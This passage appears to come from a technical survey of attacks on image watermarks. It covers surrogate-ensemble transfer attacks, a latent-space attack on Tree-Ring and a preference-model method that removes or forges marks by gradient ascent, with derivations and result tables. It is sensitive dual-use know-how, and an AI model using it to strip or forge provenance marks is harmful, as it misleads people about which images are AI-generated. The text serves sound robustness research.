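where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, $\cos\theta=1$ and the surrogate is as good as the detector. If they are perpendicular, the surrogate's score collapses and the real score stays where it was.

Two random directions in a space with $D$ dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a $|\cos\theta|$ of about $1/\sqrt D$. For a 1024 by 1024 colour image, that is roughly 0.0006. An attacker whose surrogate had nothing in common with the detector would therefore have to move the image more than a thousand times as far as one using the detector's own gradient, and half the time would move it in the wrong direction.

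Training a classifier does little to control this angle, because it rewards correct answers on ordinary images, while the attack depends on how the answer changes when someone alters the pixels in ways not seen in those images. Two networks can agree on every test image and still have unrelated gradients. The attacker cannot measure the angle without access to the detector, so he needs another way to make a good match likely.

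### Many surrogate watermarking models

In *A Transfer Attack to Image Watermarks*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) returned to surrogates that decode messages, but used up to 100 of them. They reasoned that an edit that changes the messages many different decoders extract will probably also change the one the owner's decoder extracts. The attacker trains all the surrogate encoders and decoders on images he has collected, and the only watermarked image he needs is the one he wants to clean.

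For $K$ surrogate decoders $g_1,\dots,g_K$, which read the messages $\hat c_1(y),\dots,\hat c_K(y)$ from the marked image, he solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ell\big(g_i(y+\delta),\,-\hat c_i(y)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le r .$$

The minus sign means that the goal for each surrogate is the flipped message. Since a two-sided detector would catch a complete flip, the search stops early, once the surrogates' readings are close enough to their goals on average. Flipping then has an advantage over a random message because the easiest bits to change flip first, while a random message may require changing some that are very hard to change. Hu and colleagues also tried computing a separate edit for each surrogate and averaging the edits, but this failed. Only an edit that worked on all the surrogates together transferred.

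With 40 surrogates, the attack always evaded a 30-bit HiDDeN detector that shared the surrogates' architecture, and the largest pixel change averaged 23 grey levels. Achieving the same result against a ResNet detector required 60 surrogates and an average largest change of 36 levels. With 100 surrogates, more than 85% of images evaded every HiDDeN version in the main tests, with an average largest change of less than 64 levels. These changes are much larger than the 2 levels that defeated Tree-Ring, but the structural similarity index, which equals 1 for identical images, stayed above 0.92.

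### What the transfer bound says

Hu and colleagues also derived a bound that links the attack's success to the correlation between the surrogates and the real decoder. Consider bit $j$ of the message. Let $e_j$ be the probability that the edit flips this bit in the real decoder. Let $u_{ij}$ be the same probability in cases where surrogate $i$'s bit has flipped, and $v_{ij}$ in cases where it has not. Once the attacker has seen what all the surrogates read, the probability that the real bit has flipped is

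$$p_j=\min\Big(1,\ e_j\prod_{i\ \text{flipped}}\frac{u_{ij}}{e_j}\ \prod_{i\ \text{not flipped}}\frac{v_{ij}}{e_j}\Big).$$

If $a_j$ is the probability that the real decoder read the bit correctly before the attack, the probability that it does so afterwards satisfies

$$\max(a_j-p_j,\,0)\ \le\ P(\text{bit } j \text{ correct})\ \le\ 1-\lvert p_j+a_j-1\rvert .$$

If the decoder makes no mistakes on unattacked images, $a_j=1$ and both limits equal $1-p_j$. The attacker wants $1-p_j$ to be near one half for every bit, so that the decoder's output looks like its output for an unmarked image.

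The product explains why using many surrogates can help. Suppose a bit flips in the real decoder 30% of the time overall, and 33% of the time when it has flipped in a given surrogate. That surrogate alone multiplies the estimate by only 1.1. Ten such surrogates whose bits have all flipped multiply it by 2.6, which raises it from 30% to 78%. But if a surrogate is unrelated to the real decoder, then $u_{ij}=e_j$ and the factor is exactly 1, so adding unrelated surrogates doesn't change the estimate.

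The calculation assumes that the surrogates' readings are independent of one another, both overall and for any given reading by the real decoder. Hu and colleagues tested overall independence on pairs of surrogates and found that it roughly held. They also assumed that each bit in the real decoder depends only on the bits in the same position in the surrogates. When the real message is longer than the surrogates', the bounds for the extra bits are just 0 and 1. In the experiments, the measured bit accuracy mostly fell inside the predicted range.

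Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024) pointed out in *The Efficacy of Transfer-based No-box Attacks on Image Watermarking* that an attacker can't compute this range himself. Estimating $e_j$, $u_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ takes many readings from the real decoder, which he doesn't have. The bound can explain a success afterwards, but he can't use it to predict whether the attack will work on a scheme he knows nothing about.

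### How much the surrogates must share with the target

Wu and Chandrasekaran used the surrogates that Hu and colleagues had shared, all of them HiDDeN models, to test the attack on HiDDeN, StegaStamp, RivaGAN and MBRS. With 50 surrogates, 99.8% of the images marked with HiDDeN evaded detection. The rate never exceeded 21.1% for the other schemes. The attack failed even on a version of MBRS that Wu and Chandrasekaran had trained on the same image collection and at the same image size as the surrogates, although MBRS follows the same general framework as HiDDeN.

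This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who reported success rates above 77% on five schemes. In that test, however, every target was closely related to some of the surrogates. Half the surrogates were HiDDeN models and half were StegaStamp models, while the targets were HiDDeN, StegaStamp, a smoothed version of each, and Stable Signature, which learns its watermark with the help of HiDDeN.

Hu and colleagues reported one success on a very different kind of scheme, an older wavelet-based method that Stable Diffusion used. But that method is fragile enough that ordinary noise can also remove its marks. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how the attack would perform against an entirely new design. Wu and Chandrasekaran stopped at 50 surrogates because of computing time, so they did not rule out that 100 would have done better.

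They also found that an attacker who knows the scheme hardly needs the gradient. Their own attack uses a single surrogate. The surrogate's decoder reads a message from the marked image, the attacker flips every bit, and the surrogate's encoder writes the flipped message into the same image. In 11 of 12 configurations of HiDDeN, this matched or beat the 50-surrogate attack. Run time fell from about 42 minutes to less than half a second, although the changes were more visible and the results varied considerably between surrogates. It too failed on other schemes. In these experiments, then, the attack worked because the attacker had trained the surrogates on the right scheme, and the optimisation mainly made the edits less visible.

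### A surrogate in Tree-Ring's latent space

In *A Crack in the Bark*, Lin and Juarez (2025) identified a part of Tree-Ring's detector that an attacker can often download, the image generator's autoencoder. Many companies build their generators around a public autoencoder or publish the one they use. Tree-Ring's detector first passes the image through this autoencoder, so Lin and Juarez did the same before giving the result to their surrogate.

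They watermarked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained a ResNet-18 classifier on 7,000 of them and 7,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier took as input the Fourier transform of each image's latent representation instead of its pixels. To attack a picture, they encoded it, followed the classifier's gradient in the latent space until the classifier classified it as unmarked, and decoded the result. The edit therefore acted on about 16,000 latent values instead of nearly 800,000 pixel values.

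Before the attack, the real detector found 96.8% of marked images at a false positive rate of 1%. Afterwards it found about 4%, and the pictures looked almost unchanged. Lin and Juarez then varied the input to the surrogate, with the same two groups of images each time:

| Input to the surrogate | Surrogate's accuracy on held-out images | Marked images found after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.5% | 48.5% |
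| Latents taken directly from the generator | 100% | 34.3% |
| Latents recovered with the autoencoder | 98.5% | 3.9% |

The least accurate surrogate gave by far the strongest attack. Even the generator's own latents, which a real attacker could not get, gave a weaker attack than recovered latents. The detector also uses latents recovered from the finished picture. Lin and Juarez attribute the weaker result to differences in distribution and scale between the two kinds of latents.

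The attack depended heavily on having the right autoencoder. With a fine-tuned descendant of that autoencoder, the detector still found 12.5% of marked images. With an unrelated one it found 48.6%, about the same as for the pixel surrogate, and on a diffusion model that uses no autoencoder it found 48%. Lin and Juarez tested only Tree-Ring. They expected other schemes with a distinctive mark in the latent space to be vulnerable, but that expectation does not cover marks such as StegaStamp's, whose detector works on the pixels.

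The 1% false positive rate is also much looser than the one-in-a-million rate discussed earlier. If one image in a hundred carried a mark, about half the alarms from such a detector would be false even without an attack. Lin and Juarez advised against deploying Tree-Ring partly for this reason. A stricter rate would reduce false alarms but also make removal easier.

One of Lin and Juarez's results conflicts with the benchmark by An and colleagues. Attacking Tree-Ring with a surrogate that compared the pixels of marked images with those of real photographs had no effect in the benchmark, but it halved the detection rate in Lin and Juarez's tests. An and colleagues had started from a network already trained to recognise objects, while Lin and Juarez trained theirs from scratch. Lin and Juarez suspected that the pretrained network had used broader features than the watermark. If so, the attack's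 outcome can depend on a training choice that hardly affects the surrogate's accuracy.

An attacker can avoid much of this problem by training on a clean and an altered version of the same picture, so that the network can't use content to tell them apart. But attackers rarely have clean copies of someone else's marked images. In October 2025, Souček and colleagues made their own pairs by altering clean pictures, and they trained their network to rank the images in each pair instead of classifying single images.

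## October 2025: training a model to prefer clean images over marked ones

The network used in the October 2025 attack gives an image $x$ a single score, $R(x)$, which is higher the more the image looks like an untouched photograph. Bob only needs the score to rise as a marked image gets cleaner, because he can then use its gradient with respect to the pixels in place of the gradient of the detector, which he cannot access.

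Souček and colleagues took the training method from work on language models. Developers of those models show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a "reward model" to score the preferred answer higher. In the watermark version, a photograph replaces the prompt, and the two candidates are the photograph itself and a copy with a faint pattern added. The original always counts as the better image, so nobody has to judge the pairs.

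### The Bradley-Terry model and the ranking loss

Let $x^+$ be the preferred image of a pair and $x^-$ the other one. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians presented in 1952, turns their scores into the probability that $x^+$ wins the comparison:

$$p(x^+\succ x^-)=\frac{e^{R(x^+)}}{e^{R(x^+)}+e^{R(x^-)}}=\sigma\big(R(x^+)-R(x^-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If the clean image scores 2 and the marked one 0.5, the probability is $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$. Chess ratings use the same formula on a different scale, where a score difference of 1.5 is about 260 rating points.

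Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the ranking loss, which is the average over all pairs of

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(R(x^+)-R(x^-)\big).$$

In the example the loss is 0.20. It would be 0.69 if both images had the same score, and 1.70 if the two scores were swapped. For a single pair, the gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\,\sigma\big(R(x^-)-R(x^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta R(x^+)-\nabla_\theta R(x^-)\big].$$

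The bracket raises the clean image's score and lowers the marked one's. The factor in front sets the size of the correction. It is 0.18 in the example, 0.82 with the scores swapped, and less than 0.01 once the clean image leads by 5. The network therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or correctly by only a small margin, and very little from pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

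Clean images get a higher score $R(x)$, so $-R(x)$ measures how watermarked an image looks. In their overview of the attack, Souček and colleagues describe the score as the likelihood that an image carries a watermark, which is $-R$ in their equations.

### Ranking needs no common threshold

Suppose the network gives photograph A a score of 5 when it is clean and 4 when it is marked, and gives photograph B a score of 1 when clean and 0 when marked. It ranks both pairs correctly, with a loss of 0.31 for each. A classifier would need a single cut-off score to separate clean images from marked ones. The cut-off would have to be above 4 to label the marked version of A as marked, and below 1 to label the clean version of B as clean. The best cut-off therefore gets only three of the four images right.

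Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier, treats each image separately. With a threshold $b$, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(R(x^+)-b)$ for a clean image and $-\ln\sigma(b-R(x^-))$ for a marked one. For the four scores above, the best threshold is 2.5, which gives an average loss of 0.89 per image. A network that gave every image the same score would have a lower average loss, 0.69, even though the four scores above rank both pairs correctly.

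Photographs differ from one another far more than a photograph differs from its own marked copy. A clean picture of gravel contains more fine, irregular detail than a marked picture of a clear sky, so a score that responds to faint patterns may well be higher for the marked sky than for the clean gravel. These differences don't affect the ranking loss, because it uses the difference between the scores of a photograph and its marked copy, and the photograph's own baseline cancels out.

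*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states the general rule for language models that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the scores leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out that a network can therefore reproduce the true preferences exactly even if it cannot express the true scores.

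This freedom also means that $R$ is not a detector. The loss approaches zero whenever the gap within each pair grows without limit, wherever the two scores lie, so a score of 1 may belong to a clean image or a marked one. Souček and colleagues write that an optimal model would score clean images at plus infinity and marked ones at minus infinity, but the loss doesn't require this. The attack doesn't need a detector, because Bob only compares versions of the same picture.

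Classifiers can be useful for ranking in other settings. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun and Shen (2024) argued that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order, and proposed off-the-shelf binary classifiers as another way to do this. But two answers to a prompt usually differ much more than the two images in a watermark pair, which are nearly identical.

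### Training pairs without a real watermark

Researchers who measure image quality had already found that they could make ranked pairs without human labels. Liu, van de Weijer and Bagdanov (2017), in *RankIQA*, had too few human ratings to train a large network, so they damaged ordinary photographs by varying amounts and trained the network to rank the results by quality. They knew the correct order because more blur, for example, always makes a picture worse. Because the ranking gave no absolute scale, they then fine-tuned the network on a small set of human ratings.

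*dipIQ* (2019) did something similar with 840 photographs, four kinds of damage and five strengths of each, and produced more than 80 million pairs. One photograph and its 20 damaged copies make only 210 pairs, so nearly all of the 80 million must have combined different photographs. Souček and colleagues only compared versions of the same photograph. They also didn't need an absolute scale, because Bob only follows the direction in which the score rises.

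Their clean images came from SA-1B, a large public collection of photographs. For each one, the training program makes a new pattern in the frequency domain, where an image is a sum of waves with different spacings and directions:

1. The program chooses how strong each wave is, using one of three recipes.
2. It sets the phases at random, which decides where the crests fall, and converts the result into pixels.
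3. It scales the pattern so that no pixel value changes by more than 5% of the full range, or about 13 grey levels. Some patterns are grey and others coloured.
4. Half the time, it multiplies the pattern by a map of just-noticeable differences, which confines it to busy parts of the picture.
5. It adds the pattern to the photograph, then applies the same random edits and the same crop to both versions, so that they still differ only in the pattern.

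The three recipes produce patterns that look quite different. The wave recipe uses a few isolated frequencies, which produce overlapping ripples across the whole picture. The noise recipe uses every frequency at a random strength, with less energy in the fine detail, and produces a blotchy grain. The line recipe fills a few whole rows and columns of the frequency grid, so the same wave spacings recur along every column and row of pixels. The just-noticeable-difference map serves the same purpose as the masks in the copy attack of 2000, and it makes some of the training patterns adapt to the image, as carefully designed watermarks do.

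None of these patterns comes from a watermarking scheme or carries a message. The network never has to read one.

Variety matters because a network will use any shortcut that the training pairs allow. If every added pattern were the same kind of ripple, the network could rank all the pairs by checking for that ripple, without learning anything about photographs, and it would probably miss a watermark of a different shape. When the patterns are of many kinds and new each time, memorising them stops working, and the reliable approach is to learn how unaltered photographs look. In the 2001 denoising formula, this knowledge was the term $p_x$, the model of natural pictures. This explanation of why variety matters is plausible, but the experiments support it only indirectly.

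The pairs also include no examples of lost detail, because every pattern adds something to the photograph. The network therefore never learns that a blurred picture is worse than a sharp one. Souček and colleagues found that the attack can smooth over water, trees, grass and clouds. They suggest that also training on blur, which the image-quality researchers had included from the start, would partly correct this.

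The network is a small version of ConvNeXt V2, a standard image-recognition design. Souček and colleagues trained it on about 15 million examples. Like Lin and Juarez, they trained from scratch rather than starting with a network that had already learned to recognise objects. Training took 60 hours on eight graphics processors. For comparison, they trained the rival forging method that imitates a given watermark, which took six days on the same number of processors for each watermarking scheme, whereas the preference model needs no retraining for a new scheme.

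### Pairs nudged along the model's own gradient

A network can rank all these pairs correctly and still have a useless gradient, as some accurate surrogate classifiers did. When Souček and colleagues followed the gradient of a network trained only on the pairs above, the watermark remained and artefacts such as checkerboard patterns appeared.

They therefore trained the network on its own mistakes. The training program takes the marked image and moves it a little in the direction that raises its score,

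$$\tilde x^-=x^-+\varepsilon\,\nabla_x R(x^-),$$

and then trains the network to prefer the clean photograph to this nudged image as well. The nudge is the same edit that Bob would make with the network in its current state. As long as it is smaller than the added pattern, it cannot have removed the whole pattern, so the clean photograph is still the better image. If the score has risen because of a new checkerboard, the loss goes up, and the next update of the weights lowers the reward for checkerboards.

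A short calculation shows what this does to the gradient. For a small nudge, the score rises by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x R(x^-)\rVert^2$, so

$$R(x^+)-R(\tilde x^-)\approx\big[R(x^+)-R(x^-)\big]-\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x R(x^-)\rVert^2 .$$

The bracket is the gap for the ordinary pair, which training is designed to widen. The last term penalizes steepness in any direction. The network can widen the gap and keep the penalty small only if its score rises towards the clean photograph and stays nearly flat in other directions.

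Let $\omega=x^--x^+$ be the added pattern, and let $\theta$ here be the angle between the gradient and the straight path from the marked image back to the clean one. The gap for the ordinary pair is then about $\lVert\nabla_x R\rVert\,\lVert\omega\rVert\cos\theta$, and the network ranks the nudged pair correctly only if

$$\cos\theta>\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x R(x^-)\rVert}{\lVert\omega\rVert}=\frac{\text{length of the nudge}}{\text{length of the pattern}} .$$

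A network ranks the ordinary pair correctly if the cosine is positive. But if $\cos\theta=0.01$ and Bob followed the gradient, 99.99% of the energy of his edit would go into changes unrelated to the pattern. With a nudge half as long as the pattern, correct ranking requires a cosine above 0.5, so at least a quarter of the energy goes into removing the pattern. The formula also shows that the nudge must be shorter than the pattern, since no cosine exceeds 1. These results hold only for edits small enough that the gradient barely changes along the way.

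Souček and colleagues say the nudged images form extra pairs. In their training run, the nudged image replaced the ordinary marked one in every second batch. Each nudge consisted of two steps of random size.

The procedure closely resembles adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on images altered to fool it, to make it resist such attacks. Computer-vision researchers had noticed that this training also makes a classifier's pixel gradients show recognisable features, whereas those of ordinary classifiers look like static to a person. According to *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020), these features appear even when the training images are altered only slightly, in which case the classifier loses little accuracy.

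*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation. Natural images fill a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. Training for robustness makes a classifier less sensitive to every small change. The classifier can ignore changes that lead out of the region without losing accuracy, because no real images lie there, but becoming less sensitive to changes within the region makes the classes harder to separate. It therefore stays sensitive mostly to changes within the region, and its gradient points along the region. The paper also argues that an ideal classifier's gradient responds only to the parts of an image that carry information about the answer. In a watermark pair, the only such part is the added pattern.

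They tested the idea by comparing the gradients of classifiers with the direction in which a diffusion model would denoise the same picture. The two became more alike as the classifiers became more robust, up to a point. Beyond that point, the classifiers also became insensitive to real differences between images, and both their accuracy and the quality of their gradients fell. Nudges that are too strong in watermark training could presumably cause the same problem.

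Those experiments were about recognising objects. A closer parallel comes from image restoration, where Lunz, Öktem and Schönlieb (2018), in *Adversarial Regularizers in Inverse Problems*, trained a network $\Psi$ to give low values to clean images and high values to corrupted ones, while keeping the length of its pixel gradient at 1 or below. Their loss was

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[\Psi(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{corrupted}}[\Psi(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\lVert\nabla_x\Psi(x)\rVert-1,\,0)^2\big].$$

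The last term enforces the limit only approximately; *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (2025) notes that enforcing it exactly is rather complicated.

Lunz and colleagues proved that if the network is trained to perfection, a small step down its gradient brings corrupted images as a group closer to clean ones, and that no other function with the same limit on its slope does so faster. Under stronger assumptions, which roughly amount to low noise, one of the best possible networks outputs the distance from an image to the nearest clean one, so a step down its gradient moves the image straight toward that clean one.

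In a test on small photographs with heavy noise, Lunz and colleagues' method raised the PSNR from 20.3 to 28.2 dB. A standard hand-made rule that favours smooth areas reached 26.3 dB. A network trained directly on matching noisy and clean pictures reached 28.8 dB, but Lunz and colleagues' method needed no matching pictures. Their proofs don't cover the watermark model, which uses a different loss and has no fixed limit on its gradient. But the nudged pairs penalise steep gradients, so the two methods shape the score similarly.

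### Removing one ingredient at a time

Souček and colleagues retrained the network several times, each time with one part of the method changed, then used each version to copy watermarks from 100 images onto 100 others. They tested four schemes: the 32-bit CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and Video Seal. With the same number and size of optimisation steps for every version, the full model had the highest bit accuracy, or tied for the highest, on every scheme.

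It also changed the images the most. Its forgeries had an average PSNR of 31.3 dB, against 34.7 to 44.1 dB for the other versions. The PSNR of a forgery measures only the size of the residual that Bob pastes in, and a residual at 31.3 dB is more than four times as large as one at 44.1 dB. Souček and colleagues attribute the other versions' higher PSNR to less informative gradients. They are probably right, but the comparison is still unfair because a version that pastes in a larger residual may copy more of the watermark for that reason alone.

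They also ran the full model with fewer steps, which gave smaller residuals. The table pairs each altered version with the full-model run closest to it in PSNR. The four columns on the right give bit accuracy, where about 0.5 means nothing was copied.

| Version | PSNR | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 39.9 dB | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Full model | 39.3 dB | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
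| No nudged pairs | 34.7 dB | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Full model | 35.0 dB | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Trained on real watermarks | 36.9 dB | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Full model | 37.4 dB | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Hinge loss | 44.1 dB | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The full model still outperforms the one trained with cross-entropy. Its residual is about 7% larger, but that can't explain a rise from near chance to 0.75 on Video Seal and 0.99 on CIN. Souček and colleagues attribute the failure of cross-entropy to the missing common threshold. The result fits that explanation but does not establish it, because changing the loss also changes the steepness of the score, and therefore the size of the nudges during training.

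Nothing in the published runs matches the hinge-loss version. Its residual is little more than half as large as the smallest one tested for the full model, so it may have failed because of poor directions or because it hardly moved the images. Souček and colleagues describe it as the loss often used to train discriminators, the networks that tell real images from generated ones. In its usual form, that loss sets one target for clean images and another for marked ones, so it also depends on a common threshold. The hinge loss in *RankIQA* was different. For a margin $m$, Liu and colleagues used

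$$\max\big(0,\;R(x^-)-R(x^+)+m\big),$$

which depends only on the difference between the scores, like the Bradley-Terry loss. A poor result for the discriminator's loss would therefore say little about ranking by hinge loss.

There is strong evidence that the nudged pairs help. The full model does better on every scheme, even though its residual is slightly smaller. Without the nudged pairs, the network still copies CIN's watermark almost perfectly but fails to copy Video Seal's. On MBRS, which carries 256 bits, the version without nudged pairs averages about 65% bit accuracy, the threshold for detection at one false positive in a million, and the full model averages 81%. In the pictures, the full model's gradient also visibly points to a cleaner image.

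Training on real watermarks gives a less clear result than Souček and colleagues suggest. They used the output of the four schemes as the marked images and tested the model on those same schemes. They report that it did significantly worse than the version trained on synthetic patterns, and they attribute this to overfitting, because real watermarks vary less. At similar PSNR, the gap is large only on MBRS, at 0.67 against 0.79. The two versions tie on CIN, differ by 0.03 on Video Seal, and differ by 0.01 on TrustMark, where the version trained on real watermarks does better.

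The comparison still indicates that Bob would have gained almost nothing by training on matched clean and marked images from the schemes he wants to forge instead of on synthetic patterns. An operator therefore can't prevent this attack by keeping such pairs secret.

For the three kinds of pattern, Souček and colleagues measured removal instead of forgery, so lower values are better, down to chance at about 0.5:

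| Patterns used in training | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves only | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Noise only | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Lines only | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

They give no PSNR here, so the networks trained only on noise or only on lines may have failed partly because they changed the images too little. The amount of change can't fully explain the difference between training on waves alone and training on all three patterns, though. When the full model runs for so few steps that MBRS's bit accuracy is still 0.83, TrustMark's is 0.95. The waves-only network also leaves MBRS at 0.83 but lowers TrustMark to 0.55. No amount of editing with the full model produces both values, so the training patterns must affect which watermarks the network can find.

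Noise and lines are almost useless alone, but adding them to the waves lowers the bit accuracy on CIN from 0.98 to 0.82 and on MBRS from 0.83 to 0.64, with a slight loss on TrustMark. This is the paper's best evidence that variety helps, although without PSNR figures we can't rule out that some of the gain could come from larger edits. A pattern's appearance doesn't reliably predict its usefulness. Souček and colleagues describe MBRS's watermark as a grid of noise, but the network trained only on noise left 97% of the watermark's bits intact.

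## October 2025: changing a single image by following the model's gradient

Once Bob has a trained preference model, he freezes its weights and edits the picture instead. He starts from the marked image $x_w$ and looks for a change $\delta$ to subtract from it, so that the result scores as high as possible. Souček and colleagues write this as

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{\delta}\ R(x_w-\delta).$$

The search is plain gradient ascent. If $x_t$ is the picture after $t$ steps, starting from $x_0=x_w$, then each step is

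$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x R(x_t),$$

with a fixed step size $\eta$. After $k$ steps Bob stops. The picture he has reached, $\hat x=x_k$, is his cleaned copy, and the difference $\hat w=x_w-\hat x$ is his estimate of the watermark. For removal he keeps $\hat x$. For forgery he adds $\hat w$ to another picture, just as the copy attack of 2000 did with the output of a noise filter.

The formula has no penalty for large changes and no cap on each pixel like the limit $r$ in projected gradient descent, so the highest-scoring image might look nothing like Bob's photograph. The change stays small only because he stops early. If no gradient along the way is longer than $G$, the total change after $k$ steps is at most $k\eta G$. This guarantee is looser than a cap because $G$ varies from picture to picture, but Bob has the marked image and can check the distortion as it grows. No step uses the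 real detector, so he can't tell when the watermark is gone and has to choose $k$ in advance or judge by eye.

The surrogate attacks of 2023 and 2024 often failed because following the surrogate's gradient changed the image in ways that did not affect the real detector's output. The preference model lowers that risk by steering the image towards the clean original. Any working detector, whatever its architecture, classifies the original as unmarked, so it should classify a close enough copy the same way. The attack still depends on the gradient pointing roughly towards the original.

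Souček and colleagues shrink the marked image to 768 by 768 pixels, estimate the watermark at that size, and then stretch the residual to fit the target picture. Many neural schemes treat their own residuals in a similar way. In *WARP*, Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026) tested 32 watermarking schemes against 34 attacks and found that picture size generally affects how well attacks work. Averaged over nearly all the attacks, decoders misread 20.8% of the bits in pictures of 299 by 299 pixels but only 14.7% at 2040 by 1300. Most decoders shrink a large picture before reading it, which averages out fine changes to individual pixels. A residual that Bob computes at a smaller size and then stretches should survive this averaging better than pixel-level noise.

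Pasting the residual is a single addition. Dong, Li and Wang (2026), in *Residual Transferability in Neural Image Watermarking*, write the forged image as

$$y_{\text{forged}}=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(y+\hat w\big),$$

where $y$ is the target picture and clipping cuts off any value beyond black or white. In a patch of pure white, only the parts of the pattern that darken a pixel survive.

### A four-pixel example

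In a simple example, a picture has four grey pixels, each with the value 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The watermark follows the alternating pattern $a=(0.5,-0.5,0.5,-0.5)$. The encoder adds $0.04a$, which changes each pixel by 0.02, or about 5 grey levels, and gives $(0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48)$.

The projection on $a$,

$$a\cdot x=0.5\,(x_1-x_2+x_3-x_4),$$

measures how strongly a picture alternates in this way. It is 0 for any flat picture and 0.04 for the marked one. Suppose the detector reports a watermark when the projection exceeds 0.015.

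Bob's model doesn't know that threshold. It simply gives a lower score to pictures that alternate more:

$$R(x)=-\tfrac12\,(a\cdot x)^2,\qquad \nabla_x R(x)=-(a\cdot x)\,a .$$

With a step size of 0.5, each step subtracts half of whatever alternation remains.

| Steps taken | Pixel values | Projection | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.48 | 0.04 | fires |
| 1 | 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.02 | fires |
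| 2 | 0.505, 0.495, 0.505, 0.495 | 0.01 | silent |
| 3 | 0.5025, 0.4975, 0.5025, 0.4975 | 0.005 | silent |

The verdict flips at the second step. Bob cannot see this, so suppose he takes a third step to be safe. He has then subtracted $0.035a$, seven eighths of the mark. After $k$ steps he recovers the share $1-(1-\eta)^k$. In this example, stopping after three steps has exactly the same effect as adding a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{14}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and running the search to the end, so a limit on steps can replace an explicit penalty.

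To forge the watermark, he adds $0.035a$ to a darker flat picture whose pixels are all 0.3. The pixels become $(0.3175, 0.2825, 0.3175, 0.2825)$, the projection is 0.035, and the detector reports a watermark.

He could have forged the mark even sooner. After one step he had extracted $0.02a$, enough to trigger the detector when added to a new picture. The $0.02a$ left in the old picture still triggered it there. A detector that can detect a weakened mark therefore makes removal harder, but it also accepts a weak copy.

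The example makes Bob's task easier than a real attack, because his score depends on exactly the pattern that the detector looks for. With a real model, the gradient covers nearly 1.8 million pixel values, and its direction is only partly right.

### Natural texture and visible damage

The four-pixel score can't distinguish a watermark from natural detail of the same shape. Suppose the clean picture has fine ripples that alternate the opposite way from the watermark, $0.5-0.024a$, with pixel values of 0.488, 0.512, 0.488 and 0.512. The encoder adds $0.04a$, which the ripples partly cancel, so the marked picture's projection onto $a$ is 0.016, just enough for the detector to report a watermark.

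Three steps reduce the projection to 0.002, and the detector no longer detects the watermark. The steps also remove most of the ripples in the water. Neighbouring pixels that differed by 0.024 in the original now differ by 0.002. If Bob ran the same three steps on the unmarked picture, he would flatten its ripples almost as much, from $-0.024a$ to $-0.003a$.

Copying fails as well. Bob has recovered only $0.014a$, which gives a projection of 0.014 on a flat picture, just below the threshold. Texture in the target can also make a good copy fail. If the target's own texture is $-0.022a$, adding the $0.035a$ from the flat picture brings the projection to only 0.013, and the detector misses the watermark. The owner's encoder, which adds the full $0.04a$, would bring the projection to 0.018, enough to pass.

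A real mark covers so many pixels that natural texture rarely lines up with it everywhere, and a real model can use a pixel's surroundings to detect whether a ripple is out of place. The real attack still does the same kind of damage when it smooths water and foliage, and the result looks unnatural after 500 steps. Strong edges survive. In one of Souček and colleagues' pictures, a Ferris wheel's support cables stayed sharp while the uniform areas around them lost their grain.

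Removal methods based on diffusion models damage images differently, by inventing new details and textures. In Souček and colleagues' comparison, images from two of these methods scored 25.4 and 24.4 dB against the clean originals. Images from the preference model scored 31.2 dB, which means their typical pixel error was about half as large.

A forged picture can also contain traces of the picture the mark came from, because any texture the attack smooths away becomes part of the residual. To show the recovered watermarks clearly, Souček and colleagues averaged the residuals from 100 pictures, which cancels most of these traces. Bob has only one picture, so he pastes the traces in along with the mark.

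Even damage that nobody notices could reveal the attack. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained a separate detector for each of six other removal methods. Each detector identified at least 99% of its method's outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. They did not test the preference model, but such a detector might learn to recognize its smoothing because the change is regular.

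### Why a forger needs a genuine marked image

In the four-pixel example, Bob can't forge a mark he has never seen by following the gradient in the opposite direction to lower the score, because the reversed steps only amplify what is already in the picture. A flat clean picture has a projection of 0, so its gradient is zero and the steps don't change it. If the picture has a slight texture of $-0.01a$, each reversed step multiplies it by 1.5, giving $-0.015a$ and then $-0.0225a$. The detector requires a positive projection, so it never fires.

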